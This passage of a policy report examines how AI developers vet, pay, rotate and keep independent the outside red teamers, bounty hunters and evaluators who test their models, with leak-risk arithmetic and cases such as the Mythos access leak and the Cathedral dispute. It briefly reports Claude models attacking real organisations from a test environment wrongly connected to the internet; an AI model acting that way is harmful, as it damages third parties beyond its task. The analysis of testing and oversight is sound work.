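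The 9.5% and 39% figures are correct only if each tester's risk is independent, but testers at one company share networks, passwords and habits. Suppose that 100 testers work at five companies, and each company has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake that exposes all 20 of its testers' accounts, with no other risks. The chance of any leak is only 2.5%, because there are five sources of risk instead of 100. But each leak is 20 times as large, so the expected number of exposed accounts is still 0.5.

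Several companies can also share a risk, as when models from three developers caused damage from one evaluator's test environment. People can act together too, as the Sora artists did, or combine information from separate leaks, as the Mythos group reportedly did.

Some people are also much riskier than others, and a developer may not know how many people have access. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a corporate security chief, thought thousands of their employees could probably use it and said the leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). If 1,000 people each had a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 99%.

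By the same calculation, if vetting cut each person's risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, a developer could admit 100 people at roughly the same overall risk (9.5%) as 20 people without vetting.

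## How are outside researchers vetted before they get access?

To reduce the risk of leaks, a developer can ask outside researchers to prove their skill and identity, name an employer, pass background checks, declare conflicts of interest, secure their computers and sign a contract. Most schemes use only some of these checks, and Hurel and colleagues describe current access decisions as ad hoc.

Programs that recruit people to test models publish few rules for choosing them. OpenAI (2023) listed its criteria for the Red Teaming Network in seven short lines. To supplement its red teaming, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to design evaluations for unreleased models or demonstrate the models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also take applications for their jailbreak bounties.

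The most detailed public vetting rules come from programmes that weren't set up to assess AI models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak let security professionals use AI models with fewer refusals, so that they can defend computer systems or, with the owner's permission, attack them. Members of Anthropic's "Red Team Access" tier use Claude to red-team companies' networks, and Anthropic doesn't ask them to assess Claude itself. Still, both companies have to decide who can safely use a model that refuses less, and developers face the same decision with many external red teams.

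| Scheme | What members do | Who can apply | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Test models when OpenAI calls on them | Experts in many fields | Closed December 1, 2023 |
| OpenAI's early access | Study models before release | Safety and security researchers | Closed January 10, 2025 |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Look for universal jailbreaks | Individuals | Rolling |
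| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Look for universal jailbreaks | Individuals | Rolling |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Use Claude for security work | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Open |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Use OpenAI's models for security work | Individuals for the lower tier, organisations for both | Open |

### Can the applicant do the work?

In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. A year later, OpenAI had doubled the top reward to $50,000, and OpenAI (2026) described the application as asking for name, affiliation and experience. A track record shows that an applicant has found flaws before, but a plan seems more useful to a developer that wants new attacks because it shows what the applicant would try next. However, 150 words can't show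 whether the applicant could carry out the plan.

Anthropic asks for harder evidence from security testing firms that want Red Team Access. An established firm needs one public credential, such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential has to show all of the following:

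- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a test report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

These documents should expose applicants who have made up their work history, but they are weak evidence of skill at attacking a language model because they mostly concern break-ins to computer systems. OpenAI did not require technical ability or experience with AI for its Red Teaming Network, and it named 26 fields of interest, from anthropology to steganography (hiding messages). Looser criteria like these let in more testers with unusual backgrounds, but make it harder to predict who will be good at the work.

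Evidence of skill does not reveal bad intentions, and the most skilled researchers could do the most damage with a poorly guarded model. A developer that selects researchers for skill therefore has more reason to check whether it can trust them.

### Who is the applicant, and who vouches for them?

Individual applicants to the Cyber Verification Program need an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also verifies the identity of individual applicants for Daybreak, and refuses anyone under 18. These checks make it harder to apply under a false name, or to return under a new one after a ban. But they can't stop a verified person from sharing their access, as reportedly happened when members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos through an evaluation contractor.

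Both companies grant their most powerful access to organisations. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the organisation fills in a form, a company called Persona verifies that the business is what it claims to be, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. These checks can expose a shell company, and dealing with an organisation means that an employer supervises the people who use the model.

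But the developer then depends on the organisation to choose those people well. An organisation with Red Team Access can add up to 75 users from the team it named in its application, without applying again for each one. If each user had a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of at least one leak with 75 users would be 31%. At 0.1% each, it would be 7%. The organisation's hiring may therefore matter more than the paperwork it sends to Anthropic.

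In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) offered both of its tiers, Blue and Red, to approved individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI now takes applications for Red only from organisations, so independent researchers can't apply, however good their record, though some individuals may have it as an exception. A similar rule for red teaming would exclude people like the many GPT-4 testers who took part as individuals.

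### Nationality, location and clearance

OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic gave some reasons for similar limits in an early October version of its rules. It considers the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that someone will divert the model to another use, and the risk that a government could compel the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

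American companies must also obey US sanctions, so they need to check applicants' names against the government's lists. This can catch a listed person who applies openly, but not a front company or friend applying on that person's behalf.

A person's country only roughly indicates what they will do with a model. Country limits can exclude an honest researcher because of a law they oppose and still admit a dishonest one in an approved country. If a developer applied the same limits to red teaming, it might also exclude people who speak languages its current testers don't, and they are among the most likely to find something new.

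Government institutes check some of their own staff much more thoroughly. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some of its jobs require national security vetting. The Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, while Developed Vetting, a higher level, usually requires ten. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has also advertised a post that requires eligibility for Developed Vetting. It asks applicants for posts at this level for both their current nationality and their nationality at birth.

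Government investigators can check records that a developer can't, which is presumably why they want applicants to have lived in the country for years. But they can only examine the past, so clearance doesn't protect against a new grievance or an honest mistake. Clearance also slows rotation, since a gifted tester who moved to Britain three years ago might have to wait another seven years for a job that requires Developed Vetting.

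Private companies do less vetting. Anthropic requires organisations that want Red Team Access to attest that they carry out background checks, but it doesn't specify what the checks should cover. For Specialized Access, the highest tier, Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in depth. This tier is for a small group of organisations with permission to test systems such as power grids, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Vetting this tier most carefully seems sensible, since a mistake there could do the most damage.

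### Conflicts of interest

The criteria for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network include "no conflicts of interest" but don't define the term. Red teamers judge the model, and may own shares in its developer, consult for it or work for a competitor. The Cyber Verification Program has no similar rule, which makes sense because a bank that uses Claude to test its own network isn't judging Claude.

A developer can search public records for some of these interests, but it mostly has to rely on what applicants declare. A ban on anyone who works for a rival would exclude Irregular, which has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It would probably also exclude much of the small group of specialist evaluators. The developer would lose fewer testers if it asked people to disclose such work and kept them off projects where it matters.

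Screening at the start also misses conflicts of interest that arise during the work. A tester who had no connection to the developer when they applied may later depend on the developer for income.

### The security of the applicant's computers

Carelessness caused some of the best-documented failures in outside testing, and the two cybersecurity programmes now pay close attention to it. OpenAI requires individuals who use Daybreak to own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply. When organisations use OpenAI's specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, through the API, OpenAI by default accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

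Anthropic requires stricter security as access increases. The lowest tier, Defense Access, requires a second login step besides the password and API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will also require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also control its staff's devices and restrict their outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds a central login system and protection against malware.

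Anthropic can check some of this itself. For example, Red Team Access doesn't work in its developer console until an administrator has turned off API keys. Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for other requirements, such as background checks. Hurel and colleagues recommend a compulsory assessment of each evaluator's security before access begins. This would be stronger than a signed statement but take longer.

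Shorter-lived keys would have only partly solved METR's problem. Assuming a steady rate of use, a seven-day expiry would have cut the thief's spending from about $600,000 to $200,000, but the thief could have taken the replacement key from the same exposed server.

Account security wouldn't have prevented the incidents at Irregular, where Claude models attacked real organisations from a test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's separate rules for evaluators who test its unreleased models cover this risk. A developer vetting an evaluator should inspect the test environment as well as the accounts with access to it.

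### What the applicant signs

OpenAI's biology bounties require a non-disclosure agreement that covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Members of its Red Teaming Network also sign one, and OpenAI warned applicants that some work might remain confidential indefinitely. These agreements can discourage careless leaks, such as posting a screenshot, and they give the developer a legal remedy against a violator it can identify, but they don't reveal which applicants are dishonest. They may also deter honest researchers who want to publish, or who want a safe harbour, a promise that the developer won't sue them for testing in good faith.

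Some terms of access affect what later testing can show. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty agree that Anthropic can use everything they submit indefinitely, including to develop its models. This helps Anthropic fix flaws, but the models can also overfit to those testers' attacks, which makes new testers more useful.

The Cyber Verification Program normally requires members to let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. This catches behaviour that no application form could predict. Red teamers' activity is harder to interpret because their ordinary work looks like misuse. A developer would have to compare each tester's activity with the assignment and watch for anyone who suddenly collects answers outside it.

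### Tiers, renewal and removal

An applicant who passes doesn't necessarily get everything the developer has to offer. Anthropic divides its programme as follows.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, response to attacks | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on computer systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
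| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

Approval reduces only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a member who asks about biological weapons faces the same safeguards as everyone else. A security firm also needs separate permission to use its access for clients. Both limits would suit red teaming. For example, a developer can let a biologist test the biology safeguards without giving them a model that will write malware.

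OpenAI's scheme has grown stricter as its models have improved. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers that require more proof. The current tiers can differ greatly in what they allow. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attacks, such as chains of several exploits, with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised version available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

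Approval for Blue barely reduced refusals on these requests, and nearly all of the reduction came with the separate approval for Red. Blue still helps with ordinary defence on several models, but OpenAI says it does not reduce refusals on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A developer can therefore use light checks for the first level if that level grants little extra access, and keep the slower checks for the next.

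Developers also have to decide when to recheck people. Individuals can lose access to Daybreak if they turn off the required account security, and must then repeat the identity check. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, but its rules set no expiry date for approvals. It also moved the members of an earlier programme straight into the highest tier, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced, and they don't need new approval for current models.

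Carrying approvals over saves work, but the facts behind them may have changed. A tester may have a new employer, or a company may have a new owner. Programmes that test in rounds can end everyone's access after each round and recheck those who return. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts.

### Open, application-only or invited

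*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of bounty. In a public programme, anyone who registers can take part. A registered programme is similar, but only people already on the bounty platform can see it. In an application programme, the organiser shows a short description and gives the details to accepted applicants. In an invitation-only programme, the organiser looks for suitable people and contacts them.

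*From bugs to bypasses*, an article the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with UK AISI, discusses how open such programmes should be. According to Parsons, the NCSC says open programmes attract more varied reports, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. It suggests that a hybrid, open to anyone but with extra access for trusted testers, "may provide the best of both worlds".

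A good argument for the hybrid is that more people bring more ideas, while most of the danger comes from what those people can see. A stranger who attacks a released chatbot gets no access that the public doesn't already have, but the same stranger could do real harm with a version that has no safeguards or with a list of unrepaired flaws.

A program is easiest to open to everyone when it gives participants nothing that needs protecting. Vetting participants would have achieved little in OpenAI's contest on two models whose weights it had published, because anyone could download them. Anthropic likewise provides a direct form for reporting ordinary security flaws (Anthropic, 2026), but it runs its jailbreak bounty by invitation and gives participants free access to a model and a set of harmful questions about biology.

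A developer may close a programme for reasons other than distrust. In 2025, Anthropic said it had made a bounty invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. A developer with six people to read reports might reasonably limit the number of testers even if it trusted every applicant.

Anthropic's public demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers gives some idea of what open access can add. Participants held more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, and found a universal jailbreak, which invited testers had not. But the public faced much looser filters, so this is weak evidence that the invitation process had excluded people who could have found one.

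For its biology bounties, OpenAI invites a vetted list of trusted testers and also reviews new applications. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI told people who missed the first cohort of the spring 2026 round that it might accept them into a later one without a new application. A waiting list like this makes rotation easier because the developer already has people to choose from when a place opens.

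A developer with a hybrid program might fill the trusted tier by promoting the best performers from the open one. The contest Dziemian and colleagues ran suggests some caution, because attacks that beat a weak model often failed against a strong one. A trusted tier with no turnover would also become a standing team, so limited terms would help.

Even open programmes are becoming less anonymous. Parsons's company, Intigriti, reports that bounty platforms used to check researchers' identity before paying them, but now often check it before they can submit a report to a programme that offers rewards. A researcher who won't show identification may then keep a flaw to themselves or publish it elsewhere. Intigriti sells bounty programmes, so it has an interest in what companies decide, though Parsons says organisations may have to test for themselves whether a public or private programme suits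 them.

### Delays and wrongful refusals

Acceptance figures are rare, but Anthropic invited about half of the 800 applicants to its 2024 bounty. The published rules for the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak don't include acceptance rates, so outsiders can't tell how selective these programmes are.

Anthropic publishes targets for how quickly it decides on applications. In early October 2026, it aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Two weeks is twice as long as outside evaluators had to test Claude Sonnet 4. A developer that wants new red teamers for a short test therefore has to vet them before the model is ready, or it will end up using people it has already approved.

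Some refusals are mistakes. In an older version of its rules, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications incorrectly. The current version omits that warning and lets people reapply after seven days. OpenAI admits that its verification process had a technical fault, after which it removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised, but the account holders had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

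OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for a fraudster to learn what to fake next time, but it also means an honest applicant whose records contain an error may never find out what to correct. A reviewer who didn't make the first decision but can see the reasons for it could catch some of these errors without revealing the checks.

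Wrongful refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 people apply and five of them would deliberately leak something. The developer refuses four of those five, but also wrongly refuses 5% of the other applicants. It turns away about 54 people in total, about 50 of whom are honest. The share of people who would leak falls from 0.5% of applicants to about 0.1% of the 946 or so who are accepted.

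This matches the fivefold reduction in the earlier example, so the checks are worth having. But only very good checks achieve it, and even those don't prevent mistakes by honest people. The 50 wrongful refusals will also fall disproportionately on people with no employer, unusual careers or foreign documents, because they are the hardest to verify. These may be the people whose ideas differ most from those of the existing testers.

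### Does vetting pick the right people?

No public study appears to compare accepted applicants with rejected ones, so it isn't known whether vetting predicts who will find flaws or who will cause harm. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, more than half of the invitees barely took part, which suggests that vetting may not be good at selecting active testers.

Good results from people who were given access don't necessarily show that the selection worked. Claims Journal reports that partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, but many of the organisations Anthropic didn't choose might have done just as well with the same model. The vulnerabilities were also in ordinary software, so finding them doesn't show whether the partners can find flaws in Claude.

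A record without leaks is also hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has admitted 100 testers and none has leaked anything. If vetting had cut each person's risk of leaking from 0.5% to 0.1%, the chance of seeing no leaks would be 90%. If vetting had done nothing, the chance would still be 61%. The developer would need several hundred more testers without a leak, and confidence that it had noticed every leak, before the record was good evidence that vetting worked.

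## Can testers chosen by the developer be independent?

A developer usually selects the testers who assess its model, pays them, writes their instructions and grades their findings, and it may control what they publish. This gives testers reasons to be lenient. Their findings can still be correct, but when they report no problems, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the testers were lenient.

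### What a tester stands to lose

Money is the most obvious pressure on testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an auditor's pay should never depend on the results, but that this rule isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. Evaluators who charge nothing still need the developer's permission to test the next model, so they may soften a conclusion to keep their access. Some also receive help in kind, such as the free credits a developer gave METR.

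Bounty hunters feel less of this pressure. In bounty programs, the developer has the conflict of interest, because it decides which reports deserve payment. For example, the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty for ordinary security flaws give the company sole discretion to determine whether a vulnerability exists.

An unpaid expert can still look partial if the developer chose them. In June 2026, during a dispute with the White House over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sent the government's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris thought the report showed the model working as intended for cyber defence, and said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the administration was calling the researcher Anthropic had consulted a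 "radical Democrat".

Using that label doesn't refute the technical assessment. But Anthropic picked its reviewer after the dispute had begun, so a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether the company would have publicised a harsher opinion. A reviewer both sides had agreed on beforehand would have been harder to dismiss.

### Rotation as protection and as pretext

A tester who must leave soon has less future work to lose, so limiting how long testers stay can make them more candid. Suppose a developer rehires a testing firm with 90% probability after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one. With no limit, a firm that writes only mild reports after its first can expect nine more rounds of work if the first report was mild and six if it was harsh, so a harsh first report costs it three rounds of income.

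With a limit of five rounds, the same report costs the firm about one round of income. The cost falls to 0.3 rounds by the fourth round and zero in the fifth. If the developer guarantees all five rounds at the start, a harsh report costs the firm no income in any of them. These figures rest on invented probabilities, and a real firm may also worry about its reputation with other developers or hope to return later. Still, a guaranteed term seems to protect candour better than one that only sets a maximum.

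Rotation also gives a developer a way to get rid of a critic quietly. Suppose it has 12 testers and replaces four after each round. If one of the 12 is an outspoken critic, a random draw would remove that person a third of the time, so their departure wouldn't prove that the developer targeted them. If there are four critics, the probability that a random draw would remove all four in the same round is 1 in 495.

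Outsiders could notice such a pattern only if they knew who had left and what those people had reported. Members of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty are not allowed to identify one another. A developer could avoid the suspicion by setting each tester's leaving date in advance or drawing lots to decide who leaves, and by explaining any earlier removal. It would still need the power to cut off a careless tester immediately, but someone else could then review whether the removal should be permanent.

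### Rules for the people a developer pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the most detailed proposals. They concern auditors who use confidential information to check a developer's safety claims, which is a broader job than red teaming. Many of the contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in there being more of it.

One proposal is that a lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the company under audit, and that other team members should disclose any they hold. This is a compromise, because a complete ban could exclude too many people. Many experts own shares in AI developers, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Disclosure is easy, but it leaves the conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to allow for it when they judge the findings.

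*Frontier AI Auditing* also says auditors should avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. AI has so few leading developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay below that level. If a firm worked only for the six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, and earned the same from each, every client would provide 16.7% of its income. The paper acknowledges that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need other kinds of work.

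Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Developers and evaluators now negotiate terms privately, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluators were, so a developer can choose an evaluator who accepts less access or tighter limits on publication. Requiring the same minimum terms in every contract would prevent evaluators from competing in this way. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has drafted a standard called AEF-1 that covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. But a developer could follow the standard and still choose the evaluator whose judgement is most lenient.

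Cooling-off periods would require people to wait before moving between a developer and an organisation that audits it. They should apply in both directions, since an auditor who hopes for a job at the developer has as much reason to please it as a former employee does. The difficulty is again that the field is small, with a few hundred full-time staff according to the paper. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 people. If four of them had recently left one developer, a strict rule would bar at least a fifth of Apollo's staff from auditing that developer. The paper suggests that people who recently left a developer could instead do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no ties to it.

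### Access, information and time

An evaluator with no financial ties still can't reach an independent conclusion if the developer decides what evidence they see. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, matched to the standards in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
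| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The information evaluators receive can matter as much as their access. If they know how the developer ran its own tests and what its safeguards are, they can look for what it overlooked and check its claims. Better access should also benefit the developer by reducing false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a surprising result before they report it.

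However, an evaluator with special access has more to lose if the developer withdraws it. A developer can reduce this effect by basing the level of access on the kind of release, as in the table, rather than on how well the two sides get along. Evaluators also need some freedom over their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting them choose their own measures of success and widen the scope if they find something unexpected. It also recommends that developers not view or keep evaluators' test questions and results without consent, which goes further than the EU code's restriction on training.

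Developers still have good reasons to be selective about testers. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who evaluate several companies' models could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Even limited internal data can reveal a model's size and architecture. Some people also seek unauthorized access. According to VKTR, the forum members who reached Claude Mythos through a contractor's access belonged to a channel devoted to tracking and getting into unreleased models, and had tried several other methods first.

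Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised rooms for reading documents. This is plausible but mostly an argument from analogy, and some of the technical tools for private access are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. But keeping testers out doesn't stop every leak. Fortune (2026) first learned of Mythos through a security lapse that left details about it in a publicly accessible database.

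### Researchers nobody invited

Some tests work only if the developer doesn't know who is running them. For example, a criminal might split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether the developer would notice, a researcher has to behave like an ordinary customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that such researchers may have to break the developer's terms of use, and so need protection more than privileged access.

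Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' own access schemes were a poor substitute for independent research, partly because the companies chose who took part. They proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). Both promises would cover people who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws.

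The technical part is harder to deliver because a researcher's prompts may look just like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance. Alternatively, a developer could explain each suspension and offer a fair appeal.

Legal protection for testers has made more progress. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, CyberScoop reported. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. Adoption is voluntary, and a company can make the promise only for systems it controls.

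Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 shows how much a safe harbour can leave out. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research security flaws in good faith under its rules. But the programme covers infrastructure and code and explicitly excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report to a different email address. The legal promise therefore doesn't clearly protect someone who jailbreaks Claude without an invitation, and the policy contains no promise about account suspensions. The AI safe harbour field in HackerOne's record of the policy was blank, which may only mean that nobody had filled it in. Anthropic also runs separate jailbreak programmes with their own terms.

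*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions, provided they report responsibly and don't take or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions, so it matters who decides. Under its bounty policy, Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether someone acted in good faith.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

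A dispute in October 2026 tested terms like these. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The incident involved Anthropic's software suppliers, not its models, but it raises the same question of who judges an outsider's conduct. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reported that Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find.

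Cathedral said the agents reached confidential information about staff and internal discussions of Anthropic's advanced models. It also said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said these didn't include model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up.

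Under Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists. They may not keep any data, and they may not tell anyone else about the flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. Both sides' logs could probably show what Cathedral did, but whether it complied also depends on how much proof is enough, and people can disagree about that. Anthropic decides both questions for the purposes of its safe harbour, although the findings embarrassed the company.

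Cathedral isn't a neutral party either. OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $160 million to develop AI for US military cyber operations, and Tangermann reports that at least three federal agencies use it as a contractor. A break-in at a famous AI company is good advertising for such a business. Testers may be tempted to understate problems if the developer pays them and to overstate problems if they come uninvited. An independent referee with access to both sets of logs would help in either case, but the bounty rules don't provide for one.

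The rules on timing are also uneven. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company now gives other organisations 30 days before it discloses serious flaws in their software and 45 days for less serious ones, down from 90 days for both. Outsiders who find a flaw at Anthropic have no such deadline. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but they must wait for its written confirmation, however long that takes. Anthropic could easily apply the same deadlines to itself. For jailbreaks that extract weapons information, researchers could be allowed to publish the existence and severity of the flaw but not the method.

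### Who else could choose the testers?

Several remedies would take some of these powers away from the developer. The table shows what each would prevent and what a determined developer could still do.

| Remedy | What the developer could no longer do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body accredits testers | Hire someone unqualified | Pick the most lenient accredited tester |
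| A regulator or accreditation body assigns testers | Pick a lenient tester or drop a critic | Delay or narrow their access |
| A shared fund pays testers | Reward a mild report with more money | Withhold access to later models |
| Testers may publish after a fixed delay | Bury a finding | Dispute it in public |
| The developer must give reasons for refusals and removals, with an appeal | Drop a critic silently | Invent a plausible reason |

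*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a Politico report on a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly sent to members of Congress. Under the draft, which relies mainly on registration, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but if developers also chose which registered evaluator to hire, an evaluator would still have a reason to worry about losing the next contract.

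The best evidence for going further comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which a random selection of factories had auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and a second team rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors reported more truthfully under this system, and the factories then polluted less.

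The experiment changed the assignment, pay and checking at the same time, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled pay would achieve alone. Pollution readings are also easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney. If a red team reports no jailbreaks, a second team's failure to find one doesn't show that the first team tried hard. The organisers of an AI scheme would probably need to plant known flaws or inspect the testers' logs to get the same benefit.

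*Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money for the pool, but recommends none of them yet. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but this applies only to harms they cover, and some have begun to exclude AI. A levy could be small. A 0.1% levy would raise $100 million from every $100 billion of revenue, more than the £66 million that UK AISI receives each year. The paper calls for progress on payment by the end of 2026.

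If a public body chose the testers, political pressure could replace commercial pressure. The June dispute shows how quickly officials can make an expert's politics an issue. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that several governments appoint and remove the oversight body's board members, and that a significant share of them come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Such a body could also decide when testers rotate, as Raji and colleagues suggest for the one they propose. But setting one up would take years, and it might know less than the developer about who is good at breaking models.

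A developer can write publication rights and reasons for removal into its contracts, so neither needs a new institution. There is also a partial precedent for handling secrets. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR read the unredacted version and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. An outsider could similarly check that a developer had removed only dangerous details from a tester's report, not embarrassing ones.

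A developer could also give up control of only some places. In the earlier arrangement of eight standing testers and four fresh ones, it could keep choosing the eight, so that it retains experienced people it trusts, and let an outside body choose the other four from a vetted list. The developer could still reject a candidate on security grounds if it gave that body its reasons.
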